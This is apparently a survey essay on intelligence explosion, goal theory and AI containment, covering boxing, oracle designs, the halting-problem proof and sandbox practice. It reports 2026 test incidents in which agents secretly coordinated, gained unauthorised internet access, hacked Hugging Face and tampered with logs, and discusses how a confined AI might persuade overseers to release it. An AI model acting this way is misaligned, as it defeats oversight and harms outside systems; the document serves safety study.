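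Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about something. Hanson expected AI to remain a collection of specialised systems, and general models have gone far beyond that. But a comment in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that computing power turned out to matter much more than Yudkowsky's models implied. This makes a leap by a small project less likely, because a project can't get a data centre by rewriting its code. Yudkowsky's scenario also needed a superintelligence to predict protein structures, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a system that can do nothing else, largely solved that problem in 2020.

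### How large a lead would be decisive?

Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) and its readers tried to estimate how large this lead must be. A team with a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. Christiano pointed out that even then it would produce only a modest fraction of world output, and that at 1,000 times its original productivity it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

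Leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars a year. For a company that spends $50 billion, a 200-fold gain would have the same effect as the 10,000-fold gain in the original example.

However, an aggressor may not need most of the world's output. One reader suggested that overpowering the main armies or stealing faster than the economy grows would be enough. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the reverse, unless the company's abilities jumped before anyone expected it. Another reader pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease and local rebels had helped them. But an AI could find human allies too.

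Speed largely determines whether a small lead becomes a large one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* observes that Bostrom's main argument for a decisive advantage relies on a rapid takeoff. Chan and colleagues' earlier worked example can show how much speed matters. Suppose a second laboratory follows the same path as the first, always six months behind. With r at about 1.4, the leader's software is 2.7 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts, and about 50 times as efficient after 17 months. With r at about 0.7, the leader's software starts out 2.4 times as efficient, but this falls to 1.2 times by the leader's ninth doubling.

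The present gap between developers supports Hanson's view. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best downloadable models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. Ideas spread through papers, staff and products. But public comparisons miss the stronger models that laboratories keep for their own use, and the calculation above suggests that a gap would widen mainly after acceleration had begun. METR's estimate of the recent speed-up was higher for Anthropic than for all developers together, which could be an early sign of a widening gap or a quirk of the benchmarks.

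### Drexler's many services

Vinge had criticised Drexler's proposals for confining AI. Drexler later questioned whether a superintelligence would be a single agent at all. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which one system translates, another designs chips, and others search for better learning algorithms. Each has a limited task and budget, and stops when it has delivered a result. Together, the services can do anything a superintelligence could, including developing new services.

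This allows an intelligence explosion in which no machine improves itself for its own ends. The improvement loop runs across an industry, and people choose which services to build and how to use them. *AGI continues default trends* similarly treats general AI as a continuation of ordinary software.

But customers also want agents. A company that can buy planning, coding and purchasing services will be tempted to connect them and tell the combined system to increase the company's profits. Developers now sell agents that do roughly this and work for hours or days with little supervision. People may still build a single all-purpose agent, even though Drexler was probably right that superhuman ability does not require one.

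### Goals and the means to reach them

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, if the makers of a chess program reversed its scoring, it would try to get checkmated, and forcing an unwilling opponent to checkmate you takes at least as much skill as winning. The thesis does not establish which goals are likely. The reason to expect wrong goals is that training can reward unintended behavior, as when the coding agent gets rewarded for rewriting its tests.

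Instrumental convergence is the idea that some aims are useful for most goals. These include avoiding being switched off, gaining resources, becoming more capable and preventing changes to one's goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a machine whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build computers. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without attempting this. That is mild evidence that a system can pursue a very hard goal within limits, at least when people set the limits and the system is capable of achieving the goal.

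Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that superintelligence could escape human control and that intelligence can be combined with any goal. They object to combining the two claims because each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to outwit humanity, and that this includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. Orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. A chess program has a lot of instrumental intelligence but is not dangerous, because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

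Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved Go program. In the usual argument, the program could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it would never conclude that killing everyone is bad or that some things matter more than Go. They see no principled reason why it could reach the first two conclusions but not the others.

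Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could think all of these thoughts, but doubts it would accept them, because it can judge a new goal only by the standard of its current one. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would ask whether switching to protecting ecosystems would produce more paperclips, and usually it would not. Häggström allows exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changes its goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

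This seems a good answer if the machine has a definite final goal. Müller and Cannon's best remaining reply is to appeal to moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants. A superintelligence might discover such truths, and Häggström leaves the matter open. But it would also have to care about them, and even a convinced moral realist would be rash to bet on that.

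Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that machines have no drive to dominate because they did not evolve. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and some of them an urge to dominate others. Russell's coffee machine is a reply to this, since it resists being switched off without having any instinct. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. This offers little reassurance because designers don't currently write objectives into their systems directly. They reward behaviour and hope the model has learned the right thing from it.

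### Are trained systems maximisers at all?

Häggström and Russell picture an agent that pursues one fixed goal. Some researchers doubt that training produces such agents. A reward changes a model's weights so that similar behaviour becomes more likely, but this does not give the model the goal of getting rewards, or any other goal. Training could just as well produce a large set of habits that apply in different situations. Häggström concedes that it is debatable whether even people have final goals.

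Even if a clever system must be rational, in the sense of acting as though it maximises some quantity, it need not want to survive or gain resources. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour can count as maximising something. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises twitching in exactly the way it does. A system would want to survive or gain resources only if it cared about results in the world, over a long enough time for resources to help.

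Commercial pressure makes that more likely. Companies train agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles, and an agent that finds ways around obstacles earns more reward. Even a goal that lasts for only one task may be enough to cause trouble.

The clearest evidence comes from tests at OpenAI that METR and Redwood Research investigated in August 2026. As Chan and colleagues recount, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity problems in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI had accidentally given them some tasks that they could not solve legitimately, and many of the agents expected an automatic evaluator to look for cheating.

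Cotra, who took part in the investigation, said in September that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access without a specific idea of how it would help them cheat. They treated it as generally useful for the group. This is instrumental convergence in practice, and the agents' final goal was only to pass a test. It also counts against LeCun's view, because nobody had given these agents a desire for freedom or resources. The case also shows that giving many systems separate, limited tasks, as Drexler proposes, does not guarantee that they will stay separate.

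The incident fits the picture of a single-minded maximiser less well, because some agents gave up their own working environments to pass data to others and so did not put their own survival first. According to Chan and colleagues, current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work, but they mostly do useful work for the people who run them. Present models seem to have many partly conflicting tendencies, some of which become dangerous under enough pressure from a task. It is not yet known whether further training would merge these tendencies into stable long-term goals.

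### Which combinations lead to which harms

Loss of control requires systems whose goals differ from what people intended. It does not strictly require speed or concentration, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that it could happen without an explosion. The table shows how the three factors combine.

| Goals of the systems | Who has the strongest ones | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
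| As intended | One project | Its leaders can seize power before others react | Others have time to resist, bargain or attack first |
| As intended | Many actors | New weapons may arrive before the defences | People can adapt to more of the disruption, but may gradually hand over influence |
| Not as intended | One project | Loss of control, with little time to correct it and no rival system to stop it | The project can find and repair faults, unless the system hides them |
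| Not as intended | Many actors | Several systems escape control, perhaps with the same fault | Repeated accidents give warning, but competition discourages repairs |

Automated research makes the cases in the third and fourth rows worse. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, and that people who no longer do the research may lose the skill to notice it. Having many developers helps only if their systems fail in different ways, and they may not if they are trained on similar data with similar methods, or if one AI helps to build the rest.

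Speed can do harm even when every system does what its user wants. An AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and administer it. In computer security, by contrast, attack and defence might speed up together. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore objects to the common view that everything depends on alignment.

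The prospect of concentrated power can cause a war before anyone has a decisive advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a state that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has a reason to attack first, even if the expectation is mistaken. The same expectation encourages states and companies to race. The paper criticises a version of the argument for racing in which each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. But these numbers leave out the danger to the winner. If we subtract 2 points from any side that races, to account for the added risk of war or takeover by AI, then holding back is better as long as the other side does too.

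The remaining danger is that a small group uses an obedient system to take power. Coups have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse to take part. Chan and colleagues expect that automating state functions would reduce how many people a ruler has to persuade, and secret access to the best models could help a group gain power in the first place. Aligning a system with the goals of its makers or users does not prevent this, and would make the system a more reliable tool for taking power. A system that refuses such orders from anyone, including its makers, would help, as would outside control over who may give the system orders.

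## What containment means and how it has been proposed

People who cannot be sure of a system's goals can still try to contain it by limiting what it can affect or communicate with. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, set two requirements for a container. It must stop the system from tampering with its surroundings without permission, and it must keep the researchers' observations accurate while they test the system. If the system can edit the logs that its makers read before deciding whether to release it, the container has failed, even if nothing gets out.

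Most writers use "containment", "boxing" and "confinement" interchangeably, but *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses "confinement" only for restrictions built into the AI system and "containment" for both those restrictions and measures in the outside world. Engineers usually call the container a sandbox. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines a sandbox by its means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence recording, so a sealed room that leaves no usable record would not count.

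### Alignment, off switches, monitoring and security

Alignment changes what a system tries to do, whereas containment changes what it can do. A perfectly contained system could have terrible goals without hurting anyone outside. Nobody can do either perfectly, so developers use both. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that containment and monitoring can catch dangerous actions but do not address why a model took them.

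An off switch stops a system that is already running. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists it separately from confinement. The two differ in timing, because an off switch does not limit anything until somebody presses it. Wiener pointed out that this person also has to know in time that something is wrong. Babcock and colleagues add that a system that understands its situation may find ways to avoid a shutdown, so the switch is reliable only if something else keeps the system away from it. Getting a machine to accept a shutdown is an alignment problem, because it depends on the machine's goals.

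Monitoring shows people what a system is doing. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic checked most of its test runs by reviewing a sample of the transcripts afterwards, which can reveal an escape but not prevent it. It has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so this monitoring is also part of the containment.

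Ordinary computer security mostly guards against outsiders, such as thieves who want a company's data or the weights of its models. Containment guards against an untrusted AI that its own makers have put inside the system. The two share many tools. For example, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which hinders both thieves and its own models. The closest match in conventional security is the study of malicious software, which analysts also run in sealed environments. Babcock and colleagues found the existing tools useful but inadequate. Virtual machines, which simulate one computer inside another, had a history of faults. They also worked badly with graphics chips, which AI needs and which lacked the protections of ordinary processors.

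### Bostrom's division

Bostrom compares the developer of a superintelligence to an employer whose employee may have different interests. According to *Superintelligence 13*, from the reading group on his book, the developer cannot rely on watching how the system behaves, because a system with bad goals could behave well while it was weak. Bostrom therefore looks to two families of methods. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals.

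He describes four kinds of capability control:

- Boxing restricts the system's contact with the outside world.
- Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation serves its own goals.
- Stunting limits the system's abilities or the information it receives.
- Tripwires check for signs of danger and shut the system down if they find any.

EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists the four methods of motivation selection. Direct specification means writing the goals or rules down. Domesticity means giving the system modest goals that require little from the world. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure for working out the right goals. Augmentation means starting with a mind that already has decent motives and making it more capable. Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement to these methods, useful mainly while developers are still getting the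 goals right.

The line between the families is blurry. Bostrom puts incentive methods under capability control, but an incentive works only if what it offers serves the system's goals. Containment is supposed to work whatever those goals are, so incentive methods are not really containment.

### Ways to contain a system

The most obvious way to contain an AI system is to isolate it. An air-gapped computer has no physical connection to an outside network. Weaker forms of isolation use software. An operating system can limit a program to a list of permitted files and other resources, and a virtual machine can restrict network traffic and separate programs that share the same hardware.

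An air gap does less than people tend to assume. Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container, and an air gap helps mainly with the first:

1. The system has no inputs or outputs that its developers did not intend.
2. Logs and debugging tools show what the system really did.
3. Automatic checks can stop the system, and the system can neither remove them nor study them in detail.
4. Researchers can repeat a run and get exactly the same result.
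5. The hardware returns to a clean state after each test.
6. Experiments that run at the same time cannot communicate.

Requirement (6) matters in practice. In 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation from one another set up a message board. No tool available in 2016 met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues proposed combining several tools in layers, so that a fault in one would not open the whole container and developers would have time to notice and shut the system down.

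Developers can also limit communication between the system and its users. Roman Yampolskiy suggested restricting a system's output to a few multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues later recommended stricter limits for more capable systems. They advise against two-way conversations with an untrusted system above some level of intelligence, and they advise treating even its logs with great care above a higher level.

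Another approach is to keep the system weak, for example by withholding information or computing power. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* includes "takeoff limits", which restrict a system's ability to improve itself. These limits would directly constrain an intelligence explosion, but they are the opposite of what a laboratory wants when it uses AI to speed up its own research.

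The least ambitious proposal is to contain a system only during testing. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) agrees with the critics that containment is not a long-term solution, but proposes it as a tool for developing systems with more robust safety properties. One such property is value learning, in which the system learns what people value and furthers it. Another is corrigibility, which means that the system helps its developers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. A system with both properties would not need containment, but developers rarely get software right on the first try, so they would contain early versions while testing them.

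This proposal is circular, a problem the three authors had noticed in 2016. Developers test a system to learn whether it is dangerous, but if it is dangerous enough, the test itself is unsafe.

### The case for modest containment early

Most early proposals were so restrictive that no project facing competition would adopt them. Babcock and colleagues argued that less burdensome measures would still reduce the risk. They call a measure light if it takes about as much effort as using a software library, medium if it noticeably affects performance or slows development, and heavy if it severely reduces the system's usefulness or makes it much harder to develop. They thought that AI research in 2016 needed only light containment and that researchers would not have accepted more. They doubted that light containment would be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

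Their reasons for starting early are practical. Secure software needs years of use and inspection before anyone should trust it for something critical, and standards take a long time to agree on. Researchers also need time to fit containment into their ordinary tools. The three authors warned in 2017 that if containment is too awkward, somebody will eventually break an important protection to get around a limitation. The first system with human-level ability might also emerge unexpectedly from an experiment on something narrower that nobody had thought to contain.

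Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports this argument. The company found that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It now asks outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. They also have to state the limits of the exercise in the prompt and monitor the model as it works. Babcock and colleagues had recommended layered protection, isolation and intrusion detection ten years earlier, and none of these needed a theoretical breakthrough.

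Governments now give similar advice. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, recommends limited permissions, credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and tests of the emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. All this supports modest containment of systems near human level, but Babcock and colleagues did not claim that such containment would hold a superintelligence.

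### Oracles

An oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits Bostrom with the name. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied oracles because the general problem of controlling a superintelligence had proved considerably harder than expected. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

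Even a perfectly contained AI can affect the world through people who act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) therefore makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one of an oracle's possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would give that answer to any question. The paper proposes two designs that should be safe even under this assumption.

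### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Suppose the operators switch the oracle off before anybody reads its answer. It then gains nothing by influencing the reader, but it gains nothing by telling the truth either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* solves this by hiding a small, random share of the answers from everyone. When an answer stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When people do get to read the answer, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero. In symbols:

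reward = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, o is the oracle's answer, and F is the true value. S is a score that is highest on average when the oracle gives its honest expectation, such as −(F − o)². If the true value is equally likely to be 4 or 8, an answer of 6 always scores −4, while an answer of 8 scores 0 or −16, which averages −8.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with predictions of company profits. Investors and customers react to a published prediction, so the actual profit is 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The table applies this rule to a company that would have made a profit of 6 if nobody had seen a prediction.

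| Oracle's prediction | Profit if people read it | Error if people read it | Error if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy does best by predicting 10.5, because that prediction makes itself true. This is a kind of manipulation, though it requires no malice. A counterfactual oracle does best by predicting 6, because it is rewarded only when nobody has seen its prediction. For the same reason, it gains nothing from an answer that would persuade its reader to release it. If somebody reads the answer, the oracle has already received no reward, and if nobody does, the answer persuades nobody and is scored as a bad forecast.

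The table also shows a drawback of the design. People who read the prediction of 6 will see a profit of 7.8, so publishing the prediction makes it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on 26 such companies. Its error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. These errors hardly matter for some questions. For example, someone who asks whether a dam will fail wants to know what will happen if nobody hears a warning.

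The practical drawbacks are larger. The oracle learns only from answers that nobody uses, and the automatic system must measure the outcome without being open to manipulation itself. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors have to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. They also cannot replace a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

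The design also assumes that the oracle aims for its reward and has no goals concerning what happens after its shutdown. Training does not reliably produce such a system. A model that acquired a longer-term goal would still have a reason to influence its readers. The counterfactual oracle is therefore partly an incentive method, and its safety depends on this assumption about its goals.

### Choosing from a short list

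The *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list of answers that people have already judged safe. Suppose a hospital has four possible treatments for a disease and asks which to try first. An ordinary oracle might reply with a long, persuasive argument, but this one can output only A, B, C or D. If the oracle cannot persuade a doctor to release it with a single letter, it gains nothing by trying. Its reward depends on the result of the treatment, so it does best by naming the one it expects to work.

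People can use every answer from this kind of oracle, and the reward can even depend on their judgement of the results. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of choosing a research project to fund. The funder could pay for both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

But the hospital's oracle cannot propose a fifth treatment or explain its choice. It can still influence events through that choice. If investors buy whatever stock an oracle names, the oracle can make an unlikely winner likely by naming it. A short list of possible answers prevents persuasive messages but not self-fulfilling predictions, which the counterfactual oracle does prevent. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking a low-bandwidth oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it.

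Longer lists of possible answers are more useful but harder to check. If people are confident that no 5-bit message could be dangerous, the oracle can choose among 32 answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits. Two oracles could each supply half, but the combined message might be dangerous even if each half is safe. Splitting the answer is acceptable only if people can verify the first half and settle its reward before they ask for the second. A single oracle that answers many questions raises the same problem, so it must care only about the reward for its next answer.

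Today's chatbots look a bit like oracles but have neither protection. They can write at length on almost anything, and developers train them partly on people's judgements of their answers. This training rewards a model for its effect on the reader, an incentive that the counterfactual design removes.

### Isolation against usefulness

Chalmers thought that a truly leakproof system was "impossible, or at least pointless", a remark that *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats in its case against containment. A system that affects nothing outside its box is useless. An answer is useful because it changes what its reader does, which lets the system influence the world outside the box.

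Containment limits an AI system's usefulness relatively little if the system does narrow technical work, but severely if it is a general assistant. If a computer can check a mathematical proof, it will reject a false one however persuasive it sounds, so people can learn a great deal without trusting the system that wrote it. Advice on how to run a company is much harder to check, and its whole purpose is to influence decisions.

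The trade-off affects testing too. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave agents internet access in its tests of hacking ability because a capable human attacker would have it. A sealed test would have been safer but less realistic. In a few runs, the agents used their access against real people and systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said that tests of the most capable models may need an air gap.

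Outside the laboratory, commercial pressure encourages developers to connect AI systems to the internet. *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI" whose only goal is to answer questions?* points out that developers have been quite willing to do this, and that a boxed oracle may not be able to compete with full agents. Commercial agents do have some containment. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with network restrictions. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users choose how much freedom to give it, from approving every action to letting it work alone. Letting it work alone saves more time, so the customers who benefit most from an agent will often be using little containment.

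In 2026 developers tightened containment mainly in testing. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude submitted real forms online. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed or paused some training and releases, but *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) says "neither is stopping". The Australian guidance does not cover agents in everyday use. Meanwhile, Anthropic has opened a preview of a standard that lets AI agents operate physical devices, starting with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers.

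## Whether containment can be guaranteed

People who say that containment does not work may mean any of three things:

1. Containment is impossible in principle, because a mathematical proof rules it out.
2. It is impossible in practice against a superintelligence, which would find a way out of anything people could build.
3. It fails under ordinary working conditions, because people make mistakes and take shortcuts.

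Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the others. For example, a proof about all possible programs does not help predict whether a laboratory will set up its sandbox correctly, and a badly configured sandbox is little evidence of what the best engineers could build.

### The halting problem

The claim that containment is impossible in principle relies mainly on a short proof that Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) posted online as *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They concluded there that containment is impossible, but in the journal version (2021), which has almost the same title, they concluded more cautiously that "total containment" is impossible.

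The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to decide, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is easy for many programs, but hard for a program that searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. Running it for a year would not show that it runs forever, because it might stop the next day. We know that it never stops because mathematicians proved the theorem, which took them more than 350 years.

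Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can solve the halting problem. The usual proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer for any program and input.
2. Write a program P that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. P then does the opposite. It runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever".
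3. Give P its own code. If H's answer is "stops", P runs forever. If H's answer is "runs forever", P stops.
4. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict that they will harm people, and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy would need a test, Harm(R, D), that takes the machine's program R and its input D and always finishes with a correct yes or no on whether the machine will harm people.

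To show that this test cannot exist, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and input I, and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I inside the computer, where T cannot affect anything outside.
2. It harms people, by some definite procedure that takes a finite time.

HaltHarm gets to the second step only if T stops. It therefore harms people exactly when T stops, so

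Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = yes, if and only if T stops on I.

No test can determine for every program whether it will cause harm. If a program called HaltHarm runs another program, T, and causes harm only if T stops, then a perfect test for harm would also show whether T stops. Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. When T searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, HaltHarm is harmless because T never stops, but a checker could establish this only by proving the theorem.

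Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) and that it can perform at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

### What the proof leaves open

The mathematics is sound and not very surprising. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can decide whether what a program does has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. Harming people is one such property. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* also applies the theorem to intelligence and concludes that we may be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

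Alfonseca and colleagues reach a much narrower conclusion about containment than their paper's title suggests, partly because of how they define the term. In the usual sense, a computer sealed in a room with no outputs contains whatever runs on it, without any test for harm. Their definition excludes this because it blocks harmless actions too. Their theorem rules out a filter that blocks all harmful actions and only those, but it doesn't rule out sealing the computer off.

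It also concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers work with particular ones. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, draws an analogy with mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable.

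Individual cases of a problem can sometimes be settled even when no method works for all of them. One example is the busy beaver, which Alfonseca and colleagues used to show how hard the problem is. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2021 there were still about 40 programs with only five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a proof checked by computer, though the general problem remains unsolvable.

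CSER also questions the assumption about superintelligence. Engineers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and even one that can run any program would mostly choose programs that finish and help with its task. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but this does not make people unpredictable in principle. CSER points out that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, but its argument is weaker for a system that is trying to escape, because that system would have a reason to make the effort.

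A cautious checker could deal with this by blocking every program it cannot prove safe. It would block HaltHarm whenever it could not work out whether T stops. The theorem implies that such a checker must block some harmless programs, but not that it must let any harmful ones through. Alfonseca and colleagues concede in the journal version that approximate tests are possible, but say their error rate would at best be arbitrarily small but positive. This is true if both kinds of error count, but a cautious checker's errors can all be false alarms. A time limit also helps, because if the operators stop every program after a day, a checker can find out whether T stops in time by running it alone for a day.

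A checker that blocks everything is perfectly safe, but the more it blocks, the less useful AI becomes. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricted programs could not help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what people need from AI and doesn't depend on the halting problem.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a formal definition of harm. The proof works for any definition under which at least one action is harmful, but a real checker would need a specific one. Suppose an AI system writes a page of advice for a finance minister and then halts. The halt is easy to observe, and the checker may have a complete record of the computation, but whether the advice does harm depends on the minister and the economy.

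### "Never crashes" and "does no harm"

Rice's theorem applies to ordinary software as much as to superintelligence. For example, no general method can decide whether any given program will crash. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people use their phones every day without any proof that an app will not start a nuclear war. Engineers can still prove some properties of particular programs, a practice called formal verification. In 2021, they described this practice as limited to highly restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains.

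Formal verification has become much more widely usable since then. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of public code that other programs reuse. Proofs like these used to take years of expert effort. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years during this work, which Anthropic did with a company called Theorem.

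EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the small programs used to fuzz-test the libraries, which means feeding them a huge number of strange inputs to see whether they crash. The proofs establish that these programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their own internal checks on any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not establish this, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

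This is still a long way from proving that an AI system does no harm. The guarantees cover only those 239 entry points, not every way of using the libraries, and they apply to a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip running Linux, so a fault in a real chip could still cause a crash. More importantly, "does no harm" is harder to define exactly than "never misuses memory", because it is about people rather than a computer. A computer virus that never crashes is more harmful than one that does. Even if somebody verified all the software that runs a neural network, the proof would show only that the computer does its arithmetic correctly, not what the network's answers will lead people to do.

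Formal verification looks more promising for the container than for the AI system inside it. For example, engineers might prove that a sandbox never lets a program write outside its own memory or send anything over the network. Such a proof would hold for any program in the sandbox, however intelligent it was. But an AI system might still find a way out that the proof did not cover, such as a hardware flaw or a person able to release it.

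### Chalmers's leakproof world

Chalmers's argument against perfect containment is mostly about the people who decide whether to release the AI, and it requires no computability theory. He imagined developers creating AI systems inside a virtual world. People would study the systems there and decide whether to give them access to the real world. In the ideal version, which he called a leakproof singularity, nothing ever gets out of the virtual world.

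Chalmers argued that a world sealed off to contain an AI would be useless and impossible to keep sealed. Even watching a system lets some information out, and the people watching can presumably release it. If it can talk to them, it can tell them which diseases it would cure and how many people will die in the coming days if it stays contained. A superintelligence could work out from human psychology exactly which messages would persuade them. It might not need to talk, because a system that understood its observers could act in whatever way would make them want to release it.

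So Chalmers concluded that developers would have to stop information from getting in as well. The system should have no human texts and no contact with people, and its world should contain as few clues as possible that somebody designed it. Even then, he thought a superintelligence that tried to escape would almost certainly succeed. Today's chatbots meet none of these conditions, since they are trained on human texts, including texts about AI, and talk with people.

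A little evidence suggests that a confined AI could persuade people to release it. In 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who had said that nothing could make them release it. The first two released him. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that a system that only answers questions could still manipulate people. But Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, and releasing him would have had no terrible consequences, so the result mainly shows that people who are certain they could not be persuaded may be wrong. A laboratory could require several people to agree to a release, or build a system with no release mechanism.

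Chalmers still thought virtual worlds were worth using for systems around or somewhat above human level. Keeping such systems in a simulation would almost certainly be safer than giving them robot bodies, and people could slow the simulation down while they decided what to do. He was much less hopeful about containing superintelligence, so his argument supports containment as a temporary measure.

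### Yampolskiy's broader claim

Yampolskiy (2022) goes further than Chalmers and argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that no method, including giving advanced AI the right goals, can fully control it. An earlier version, *On Controllability of AI*, says the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this is not enough when human survival is at stake.

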